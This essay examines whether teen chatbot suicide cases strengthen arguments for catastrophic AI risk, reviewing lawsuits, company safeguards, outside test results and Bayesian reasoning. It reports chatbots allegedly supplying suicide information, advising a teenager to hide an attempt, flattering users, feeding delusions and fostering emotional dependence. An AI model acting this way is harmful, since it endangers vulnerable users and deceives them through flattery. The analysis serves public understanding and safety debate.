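# Resting the case for catastrophic AI risk on teen chatbot harms: what happens when companies fix the harms

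## How teen chatbot deaths became an argument about catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so people who worry about one have mostly argued from theory, laboratory tests and expert opinion. Several American teenagers died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and their parents sued the companies. Since 2025, some advocates of limits on AI have also cited these deaths as early evidence that the companies cannot control what they build.

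The companies then added parental controls, software that estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18, and systems that pass distressed users to a more cautious model or a helpline. If those changes work, the deaths will look like a fault that a manufacturer found and repaired, and anyone who presented the deaths as proof that nobody can control AI will have to explain why their argument still holds. How difficult that is depends on what the argument was.

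### The Raine and Setzer cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) set out the main allegations the next day. Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for homework and other everyday tasks. He later confided in it about his mental health, and by December, the Raines allege, he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. They say that over the following months the chatbot gave him information about how to end his life, helped him write a suicide note and advised him not to tell his parents about an earlier attempt. Some of its replies pointed him to crisis services, but many did not. Arshad reports that Raine mentioned suicide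 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. OpenAI's software marked 377 messages as self-harm content. The parents say the company let the conversations continue because it put engagement ahead of safety.

OpenAI at first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the suit. In November 2025 it denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using the product, and that he had worked around its warnings.

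On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others against OpenAI in a single coordinated proceeding, and paused all twelve until one trial judge took charge (*Order re Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The suits all allege that GPT-4o, the model Raine used, is a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent several of the plaintiffs. In October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported four new private suits that lawyers expect to join the proceeding, filed on the same day that eight state attorneys general sued the company.

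Teenagers are a minority among these plaintiffs. Only two of the eight cases in the lawyers' original request, those of Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, involve minors, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The other three people whose deaths feature in that request were 23, 26 and 48, so a safeguard for under-18s would not have covered them.

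The earlier case concerns Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at the age of 14. He had been talking for ten months to a companion chatbot on Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit in the country against an AI company. Garcia alleges that the chatbot did not direct her son to a helpline when he expressed suicidal thoughts. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that product liability law covers products, not services, and that the court in Garcia's case treated the chatbot as a product because her allegations concerned specific features of its design. This matters to the later suits because OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service"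 in its filings.

In September 2025 Garcia and the Raines testified before Congress. Their two lawsuits concern product harm, meaning injury to users from an AI product already on the market. A court can decide such cases without taking a view on whether AI might one day kill everyone.

### From a lawsuit to an argument about extinction

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2025. "It" is superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans at every task. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%; Soares thinks it is far more likely. The month the book came out, he connected its thesis to the Raine case. Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says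 expert* (2025) quotes him as saying of chatbots that drive teenagers to suicide, "that is not a behaviour the creators wanted", and that Raine's death "illustrates the seed of a problem".

The problem he means is alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. This is easier with ordinary software, because programmers write the instructions and can read them. Chatbot developers instead write a training procedure that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system's output scores well on whatever they measure. Nobody can tell how the system will behave by reading those numbers. The summary of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with Soares, describes such systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". Developers learn how a system behaves by testing it and then, more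 worryingly, by selling it to customers and seeing what it does.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when that harms them, is the example closest to the lawsuits. A company trying to build a helpful assistant could produce it by accident, because it trains the model towards answers that people like, and people like to hear that they are right. Most users find this irritating at worst, but a companion that affirms whatever they say at any hour is dangerous for someone in despair. The Raines blame this trait of GPT-4o, together with its humanlike manner, for their son's death. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its next model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic, and it removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

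Soares gave his argument in a few sentences to the press. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to encourage a teenager towards suicide.
2. ChatGPT did so anyway.
3. So OpenAI does not have reliable control over how its models behave. There is a gap between what it asked for and what it got.
4. Companies are trying to build far more capable systems, and the gap will still be there when they succeed.
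5. A gap that costs one life in a chatbot would be catastrophic in a system that can outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone.

Step 2 rests on allegations that OpenAI contests. Step 3 generalises from a small number of conversations to a company's overall control over its models. Steps 4 and 5 are predictions. Soares bases them on the view that people cannot keep an AI exactly on target, so as it gets smarter, being "slightly off target becomes a bigger and bigger deal." He told reporters that he could not guarantee even a year before superintelligence arrives and would not be shocked if it took twelve. He wants a global ban on progress towards it, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

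Joseph Miller, director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, makes a similar argument from the Setzer case. "Nobody at Character.AI wanted Sewell to die," writes Miller (2026) in *The Story of AI Might Be This*, adding that AI systems often do not do what their creators want. Unlike Soares, he answers the objection that OpenAI had not tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from misbehaving. He argues that lawsuits, regulation and concern for their reputations have given companies every reason to try since 2022, and that they have hired large numbers of researchers, yet chatbots still encourage suicide. "This isn't just negligence," he concludes, but a hard scientific problem that nobody has solved. If companies cannot yet stop a chatbot from doing this to a 14-year-old, he asks, "what hope do we have of controlling a more-advanced AI". Miller asks for less than Soares does. He wants companies to submit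 their most advanced models to outside safety researchers before release, with enough time for testing.

Both men's use of the deaths fits awkwardly with what the Raines say. The Raines accuse OpenAI of haste and greed, not of losing control of its product. Their complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". On this account, the company chose a warm, flattering, always-available chatbot to keep people using it, and could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI is the party closest to Soares on step 1, because its defence is that it did not want this to happen and that its model kept pointing Raine towards help.

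The two accounts can both be true, since a company may deliberately make a chatbot agreeable without wanting the effect this has on a suicidal boy. But they call for different remedies. Damages and a consumer protection law may be enough if the problem is negligence. If the problem is a general inability to control what training produces, new safeguards for teenagers leave most of it unsolved.

### Three ways a fix could backfire

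Miller's question depends on the word "yet". Once companies stop their chatbots from encouraging suicide, or appear to, a listener can ask why they should not manage the next problem too. This matters less for Soares's argument, because he uses the Raine case to illustrate a thesis he holds on other grounds. But a newspaper reader who knows only the illustration may not realize that. There is also a mismatch of scale between the worldwide ban Soares asks for and the harm he points to, which a company can answer, at least in public, with a new page of account settings.

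The worry is that advocates who rest the case for catastrophic AI risk on teen chatbot harms give their opponents an easy reply once companies fix those harms. The argument backfires only if public concern, or the chance of passing a law, ends up lower than if nobody had connected the two issues. If news of the deaths makes people more afraid of losing control of AI, and news of the safeguards makes them less afraid by the same amount, the advocates have wasted their time but are no worse off. People also tend to confuse three forms of this worry.

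Belief backfire happens when a company fixes a harm and people conclude that it has also solved the deeper problem that advocates said the harm revealed. That conclusion may be a mistake or a sound inference, depending on how good the advocates' argument was. People can only reach it if they heard the argument and connected the harm to the deeper problem. A parent who sees the Raine case purely as a story about an unsafe product has no belief about superintelligence for the fix to change. It would be evidence of belief backfire if people who read the advocates' argument and then a report of the new safeguards rated the danger of losing control of AI lower than people who read neither.

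In attention backfire, concern and news coverage fall after a fix, even if the fix doesn't change what people believe about the underlying problem. Someone could still think that AI might escape human control, and say so when a pollster asks, but never bring it up unprompted again because the story that made it vivid is over. Evidence for this would be a steeper drop in coverage of catastrophic risk after a company announced safeguards than after comparable stories in which nobody fixed anything. The comparison is necessary because most news stories fade within weeks anyway.

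In policy substitution, a narrow rule or a voluntary measure takes the place of a broader one that might otherwise have passed. This can happen without any change in what the public thinks or talks about. Legislators have limited time and like to say they have acted, and a company has an obvious reason to support a law about teenagers' accounts over one about its most powerful models. It would be evidence of substitution if a legislature passed a bill on chatbots and minors and dropped a broader one, and the broader bill's former supporters said the first had dealt with the matter. Policy substitution is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires showing that the broader measure might otherwise have passed. If the broader bill never had the votes, a law to protect children from chatbots did not displace it, and people who fear catastrophe are no worse off.

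## What companies changed and how well the changes work

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to send sensitive conversations to a more careful model and to give parents controls within a month. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026. In August 2026 it combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens, a mode it turns on for any account it believes belongs to someone aged 13 to 17.

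Some of these changes alter the model itself, through further training that makes it tend to give different answers. Others leave the model alone and add something around it, such as a filter, an account setting or an alert to a parent. A teenager sees only the reply and can't tell which kind of change the company made. But Soares's argument is about what training produces, so the kind of change affects how much a fix bears on that argument.

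Most of ChatGPT for Teens lies outside the model. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that campaigns for children's online safety, tested the new mode and describes it in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) as a collection of settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. But OpenAI also gave the underlying model extra training to refuse romantic roleplay with teenagers and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

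### Parental controls and alerts

A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their ChatGPT accounts before parental controls apply, and either can send the invitation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the teenager's account then shows less graphic content, fewer viral challenges and less material promoting extreme beauty ideals, and it limits sexual, romantic and violent roleplay. Only the parent can lift these limits. The parent can also set quiet hours when ChatGPT won't open, turn off voice, memory and image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of OpenAI's training data, but cannot read the conversations. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out on launch day that teenagers can unlink their accounts, although OpenAI tells the parent when they do.

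Teenagers now get the content limits whether or not a parent links an account. In *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026), Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the aim was to make the product safe "even if you don't use parental controls". For a teenager in crisis, linking an account mainly adds the alert.

OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and if they see acute distress, they alert the parent by email, text message and phone notification. In July 2026 OpenAI added alerts for teenagers whose accounts it bans over violent activity, and in September it added alerts for eating disorders. The alerts don't change the model, and whether one goes out doesn't depend on how well ChatGPT answered the teenager.

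Common Sense Media tried to find out what triggers an alert to parents. Its testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent account, and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. They posed as teenagers who talked openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert. In wider testing that ran for weeks, the testers received four alerts. Two arrived before ChatGPT for Teens launched, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure, on an account that had sent hundreds of prompts about mental-health crises. The two after the launch arrived within an hour of the tests on those topics, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

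The testers concluded that alerts depend on a history of troubling conversations, so a teenager who has only ever asked about homework might disclose a crisis without triggering one. OpenAI objects to the method, telling NPR that the testers had not waited long enough for the links between accounts to activate (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, KJZZ, 2026). Activation takes about three hours, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

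OpenAI's objection weakens the result, because Common Sense Media does not give the number of accounts past the three-hour mark. Four alerts are also very few to infer a rule from. Neither side mentions that the human reviewers may have seen some of the conversations and taken them for tests. But OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help pages only after reading a draft of the findings, so until then a parent who linked accounts because they were frightened for their child would have had no reason to expect a delay.

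Common Sense Media says some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of the same kind of disclosure, but accepts that a product as large as ChatGPT may need a different mechanism. A bigger problem may be that many families never link their accounts. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls on social media fail to help most families because people don't understand them or don't use them. They wanted to know how many parents and teenagers had linked their ChatGPT accounts.

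### Age prediction

Safeguards for teenagers don't protect a 14-year-old who claims to be 19, and OpenAI doesn't check users' ages when they sign up. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it announced that it would estimate users' ages instead, and said it puts teen safety first when that conflicts with privacy and freedom.

A model separate from the chatbot estimates the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, how they use the account over time and the age they gave. ChatGPT applies the teenage limits if the model estimates that the user is probably under 18 and, OpenAI says, also when the estimate is uncertain. An adult wrongly placed under the limits can have them removed by sending a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document to Persona, an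 outside company. Persona gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age and deletes the image within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Predictions can also change, so the limits may be applied to an adult's account after months of use.

Age prediction leaves the chatbot's training untouched and only decides which set of rules an account gets. It can therefore fail even when the rules themselves are good. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so an error of that size across all of them would have put about 12 million in the adult version:

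100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

The true number was probably lower, because teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the protections anyway. The 12% figure also reflects a single point in time, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the system.

OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence, but it would then flag more adults too. OpenAI claimed about a billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. If 900 million of them are adults and the system mistakes 5% of those adults for teenagers, it would put 45 million adults in teen mode alongside the 88 million minors it correctly caught. About a third of the people in teen mode would then be adults. The 5% is only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published data on individual features that outsiders could check.

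Now suppose OpenAI makes the system stricter, so that it misses only 6% of minors but flags 10% of adults. It would catch another 6 million minors, but it would also flag another 45 million adults, who would have to send in a photo of their face or accept limits meant for children. Adults outnumber minors nine to one in this example, so even a small error rate among adults affects many people. A company that sells subscriptions to adults has an obvious reason to worry about wrongly flagging them.

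Common Sense Media found a more basic failure when it tested whether ChatGPT would move accounts into teen mode. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers for seven days. They sent about 1,000 different prompts, during and after school hours, about locker combinations, puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and they also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, and in one case correctly gave the user's age, but no account moved into teen mode. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on the age of the account and on habits over time, and a handful of accounts is too few to estimate an error rate. Still, OpenAI says it applies the teenage limits when in doubt, and a user saying they are 13 seems reason enough to apply them.

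### Crisis routing and the retrained model

OpenAI started testing crisis routing in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a post responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touches on sensitive or emotional topics, the system may pass the user's next message to a version of GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Routing happens one message at a time, and the switch is temporary. ChatGPT will tell users which model they are talking to if they ask.

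Routing is a layer around the models, and it only helps if the model it routes to gives better answers, which depends on training. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors had written ideal answers, rated replies and given other advice. OpenAI turned its definitions of good and bad behaviour into detailed guides, trained the model on them and measured the results, which it published in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

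| Type of conversation | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in bad answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% | about 80% |

These are large improvements, but the columns are not comparable. The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, while the baseline for the other two columns is the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The definition of a "bad answer" also differs. The automated scores and the estimates for real use count any reply that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's own guides, so some of the failures may be minor. OpenAI did not say how common such replies were in real use before the update, so we can't work out from the 65% fall how common they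 are now. The clinicians' more modest results are probably the best evidence in the table, although the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable.

Multiplying the 9% failure rate on the suicide test by the number of users would not give the number of dangerous replies, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models tend to fail. OpenAI did estimate that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At a billion weekly users, the same share would be 1.5 million people.

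Companies also have to repeat the retraining for every new model. On 6 August 2026, twelve days before it launched ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main models with two versions of GPT-5.6. In earlier tests that simulated long conversations with difficult users, the stronger version did worse on self-harm than its predecessor, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI released it anyway, saying that it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users and that it would investigate why the results differed. It also reported strong performance on its new tests for under-18s, broadly comparable to that of earlier models. OpenAI has since said that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, applies limits for under-18s more consistently.

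Common Sense Media's testers sent ChatGPT 390 prompts about mental health, before and after the launch of the teen mode. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of these prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or some other medical help. ChatGPT offered one in 77% of its replies to those 201 prompts before the launch and 74% afterwards.

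Results varied widely by topic. On prompts about depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, and on psychosis it halved. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share offering help of any kind stayed at 88%. Replies about drugs and alcohol improved greatly. The share of replies in which ChatGPT told teenagers to speak to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. But the share that asked them at least one question, such as whether they had taken anything or were safe at that moment, fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% after.

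It would be wrong to blame all of this on the teen mode. The two rounds of tests happened weeks apart, and OpenAI changed its main models during the first, so the "before" figures may mix answers from two models. Common Sense Media warns that it cannot separate a change in the model from a change in the settings. The independence of the institute that ran the tests may also be open to question. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reported that the institute takes money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates. Even so, it gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst possible rating, "Unacceptable".

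OpenAI's claim of progress is compatible with this rating because the two rest on different measures. OpenAI uses simulated conversations to measure how often replies break its safety rules, while Common Sense Media counted how often replies failed to point a teenager towards help. A model can stop breaking the rules and still often fail to point teenagers towards help, which seems to be roughly what happened. The testers judged that ChatGPT "did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm, eating disorders", or romantic and sexual roleplay. It refused to set a minimum calorie count for a tester with an eating disorder or to help her hide her behaviour from her mother. The clinicians who reviewed the replies found much of the advice sound and some of it better than before.

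These tests suggest that the current product is much less likely to help a teenager plan a suicide or hide an attempt, as Adam Raine's parents allege it did for their son. The remaining problem is mostly that it doesn't push strongly enough for help.

The exception is emotional dependence. OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that ChatGPT should not encourage dependence or imply that it has feelings. Testers ran 168 prompts about friendship, crushes and similar subjects on two accounts and found that the replies were mostly the same before and after the launch. When one tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the worry seriously and then told her, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had given the same reply in July and August. ChatGPT reliably suggested telling an adult when a teenager described a risk from another person, such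 as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the risk was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. Part of the reason these replies are hard to train away may be that none of them seems dangerous on its own.

### Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day. After the ban, teenagers could still use the app to make stories and videos with its characters. The ban restricts who can chat with the model without changing the model itself. Like OpenAI's limits, it depends on the company knowing who is under 18.

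Meta, which owns Instagram, said in the same month that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics of conversation. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters everywhere until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, its general assistant. These changes also restrict access without changing how the models are trained.

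A ban like this is more dependable than a filter because it doesn't rely on the chatbot to behave well. But it is only an option for a company that can do without the users it bans. Character.AI could drop its main feature for teenagers and keep its adult business. OpenAI wants teenagers to use ChatGPT for schoolwork, and conversations with a chatbot that covers so many subjects can always move on to other topics.

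### Altman's claim and the "adult mode"

On 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines filed their suit, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health. He said the company had since mitigated the serious mental-health issues and would relax the restrictions in most cases. Starting in December, he said, it would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations.

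Altman's post gave no figures. OpenAI had updated its default model eleven days earlier, and it published the results in the table above on 27 October, thirteen days after the post. The results support his claim if "mitigate" means "make less severe", but they don't show that the problem was over, which is how many people would have read the post. OpenAI reported failures on 9% of its hardest suicide conversations and wrote that detecting signs of suicide risk "remains an ongoing area of research". Common Sense Media, an outside tester, tested ChatGPT after the parental controls came out and found better safety features but critical gaps. It rated the product "High Risk" for teenagers on 23 October.

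The plan for erotica, which became known as "adult mode", needed a dependable way to keep minors out. It did not launch in December as planned. OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in March. That month the Wall Street Journal reported the 12% error rate, which was awkward because an adult mode that relied on the system would admit the 12% of minors it mistook for adults. Later in March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

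OpenAI's later documents fit that report. In August 2026 it was still running an extra filter to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age. Its current help page on age prediction describes two kinds of account, under 18 and 18 or older, and says that verifying an adult's age only removes the teenage limits. So in practice OpenAI did not relax this restriction as Altman had said it would. Outsiders can't tell how much this was due to concern for teenagers and how much to other business priorities.

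### Adults, long conversations and other companies

Parental alerts stop when a user turns 18. OpenAI then removes the parental controls, and the parent can no longer manage the account, according to *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Adults can choose some safety settings for themselves, but a person in a crisis may not have thought to do so. Routing and the retrained model cover users of every age, but adults still get much less protection than teenagers, even though most of the cases in the lawyers' original request involve adults.

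The protections can also miss minors. Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in, since much of age prediction depends on the user having an account.

Chatbots have been weak in long conversations from the start, and the lawsuits describe conversations of this kind. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had selected for difficulty. A month later, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with far worse results. The chatbots did fairly well in short exchanges where a user openly mentioned suicide, but "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations, the testers wrote, as quoted in Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. In one longer conversation, an invented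 teenager with signs of psychosis told Gemini that she had built a tool to predict the future. Gemini called this "incredibly intriguing" and asked what kind of tool it was.

In May 2026 OpenAI described another attempt at the problem, called safety summaries, which help ChatGPT detect risks that emerge gradually and that no single message reveals. OpenAI admitted that detecting such risks was "a difficult, long-term challenge". ChatGPT's reminders to take a break have not helped much so far. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so a teenager can apparently avoid the reminders by starting a new conversation now and then.

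The longest of these tests lasted only weeks, and the users were adults playing a part. The tests can't reproduce what happens when a lonely 16-year-old talks to the same chatbot every night for six months. OpenAI has records of real conversations like that, but outside researchers don't. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI for data and for access to products before release.

OpenAI's changes also apply only to its own products. Common Sense Media has rated Gemini with teen protections "High Risk", Meta AI and Elon Musk's Grok "Unacceptable", and Claude "Moderate". Anthropic, which makes Claude, doesn't allow users under 18, so it offers no teen accounts or parental controls. The November tests found problems in all four chatbots they covered, including poor handling of anxiety, eating disorders and mania, which Common Sense Media called "systematic failures".

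Smaller companies can build chatbots on models that anyone may download and run. OpenAI has published its teen-safety policies for these developers to use with its free classifier, and says many of them struggle even to define what they should block. OpenAI doesn't require developers to use either one, and a companion app that makes money from long conversations has little commercial reason to shorten them.

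## Whether a working fix weakens the argument

Suppose safeguards improve until chatbots almost never encourage a suicidal teenager. Whether that should make anyone less worried about catastrophe depends on what the advocate claimed the deaths revealed. Advocates may claim that this kind of harm will grow as models become more capable, that developers cannot reliably control what their models learn, or that companies under competitive pressure release products before they understand them. People often make two of these claims together, but a fix affects each differently.

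### What a fix shows about each claim

Soares told the Guardian that Raine's case shows a problem "that would grow catastrophic if these AIs grow smarter" (Milmo, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). Taken literally, this means that smarter chatbots should do more harm of this kind, so a fall in such harm as models get smarter would count against the claim. But Soares may only mean that the same mismatch between what developers want and what they get will cause some other, worse harm in a more capable system. In that case, better chatbot behaviour is weak evidence against him, but the teen deaths are also weak evidence for him, because his argument rests mostly on his theory of what happens later.

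A filter makes the claim about growth hard to test. If the filter catches more bad replies each year, reported harm can fall even while the model produces more of them. To test the claim, someone would have to check the model's replies with the filter switched off. Retraining doesn't have this problem, because it changes the replies themselves.

The difference between filters and retraining matters most for the claim about control. When Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting, it learned nothing about how to make a model behave. Passing a distressed user to a more careful model shows control over the product, and an engineer could fairly say that the safety of the whole product is what counts. But a filter works only as long as it can detect what the model is doing, and people worried about catastrophe have in mind a model smarter than its filters. Retraining is better evidence of control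 because it shows that a developer can pick a behaviour and change it. However, it doesn't show how the model will behave in situations that nobody trained or tested it on, and the claim is mainly about those situations.

A quick, effective fix strengthens the claim that companies release products too early. A company that can repair a fault within weeks of a lawsuit could probably have repaired it before release. Tech Policy Press' *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions* similarly argues that OpenAI "has the tools to prevent tragedies like Adam's death" and asks why it won't make them a priority.

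An OpenAI update from April 2025 is good evidence for this claim. It made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, on DeepLearning.AI, some testers had thought the new version seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in trials liked it. Whether the company then repairs such a fault by retraining or with a filter doesn't affect the claim. Only a record of catching faults before release would refute it.

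An advocate can't comfortably argue both that OpenAI had the tools to prevent Raine's death and that nobody knows how to stop a chatbot from behaving as ChatGPT did with him. An easier fix makes OpenAI look more negligent but weakens the case for a general loss of control.

### How far belief should fall

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a fix should matter to the claim about control. Call the claim that developers lack reliable control H, and call a fall in reported harm E. Then:

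P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the probability a listener gives the claim before the fix, and P(H | E) is the probability they should give it afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability they give to harm falling if developers lack control, and P(E | not H) is the probability they give to it falling if developers have control. All the numbers that follow are made up to show how the rule works.

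Take a listener who starts at 50%. She thinks harm is 90% likely to fall if developers do have control. She also thinks it is 80% likely to fall if they don't, because a company under public attack will find some way to suppress one embarrassing behaviour. Harm then falls, and her belief becomes:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.85 ≈ 47%

She has hardly moved, because she expected a fall either way. Now suppose an advocate had led her to think that developers who lack control could almost never fix such a thing, so that she put the chance of a fall at only 20%:

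(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

The fix is the same, and so is the starting belief. The difference comes entirely from what the advocate implied beforehand.

There is a reason to imply it anyway. While the harm continues, the stronger claim is also more persuasive:

| What the listener expects if developers lack control | Belief if harm falls | Belief if harm persists |
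|---|---|---|
| Harm will probably fall anyway (80%) | 47% | 67% |
| Harm will almost never fall (20%) | 18% | 89% |

An advocate who wants to alarm people this year does better with the second row, but if the companies succeed, the advocate loses more than they gained by using it. Miller's question about the 14-year-old comes close to the second row, since few listeners are likely to hear his "yet" as a forecast that companies will soon succeed.

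The 20% is also hard to defend. Testers can see and describe a chatbot encouraging suicide, and companies have strong commercial reasons to remove that behaviour, so they would probably make progress on it even if their control over models is poor in general. A listener who drops to 18% has therefore reasoned correctly from a bad premise. A listener with other reasons for concern is less affected by this mistake, since someone who starts at 90% would fall to 67% on the same premise.

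### Retraining without a diagnosis

In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky discuss chatbots that feed users' delusions, sometimes to the point of suicide. Writing in August 2025, before most of OpenAI's safeguards existed, they said they expected companies to reduce the problem, because current techniques are good at suppressing "visible symptoms of bad behavior". They also expected other odd behaviour to appear elsewhere. In their view, the root problem is that training gives a model only a brittle approximation of the goal its developers have in mind, which matches that goal in familiar conditions.

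They find it especially telling that ChatGPT could explain why it is harmful to tell someone close to psychosis that he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe, and then tell such a person exactly that. They argue that if a man behaved this way with his friends, nobody should give him great power, however helpful he was to everyone else. They worry about the gap between knowing what is right and doing it, and they doubt that training away one example closes it.

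*Will there be warning shots?* uses a comparison with Apollo 1 to explain its view of what a real fix would involve. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed all three of the spacecraft's crew. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could work out that a door had probably worn away the insulation on a silver-plated copper wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse, and the pressure inside made the hatch harder to open. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven later Apollo missions meant to land on the moon did so.

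Soares and Yudkowsky say that when an AI misbehaves, the developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, and perhaps tells it to stop, without learning the cause. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 by editing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It deleted a line about matching the user's "vibe" and added one telling the model to avoid flattery. More training followed, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to 6% or less of a set of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%.

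A diagnosis is valuable because it applies to more than the accident that prompted it. Once NASA knew about the wire and the oxygen, it could look for every other place where a spark might start a fire. A developer who knows only that flattery has become rarer doesn't know where else to look for problems with the same cause.

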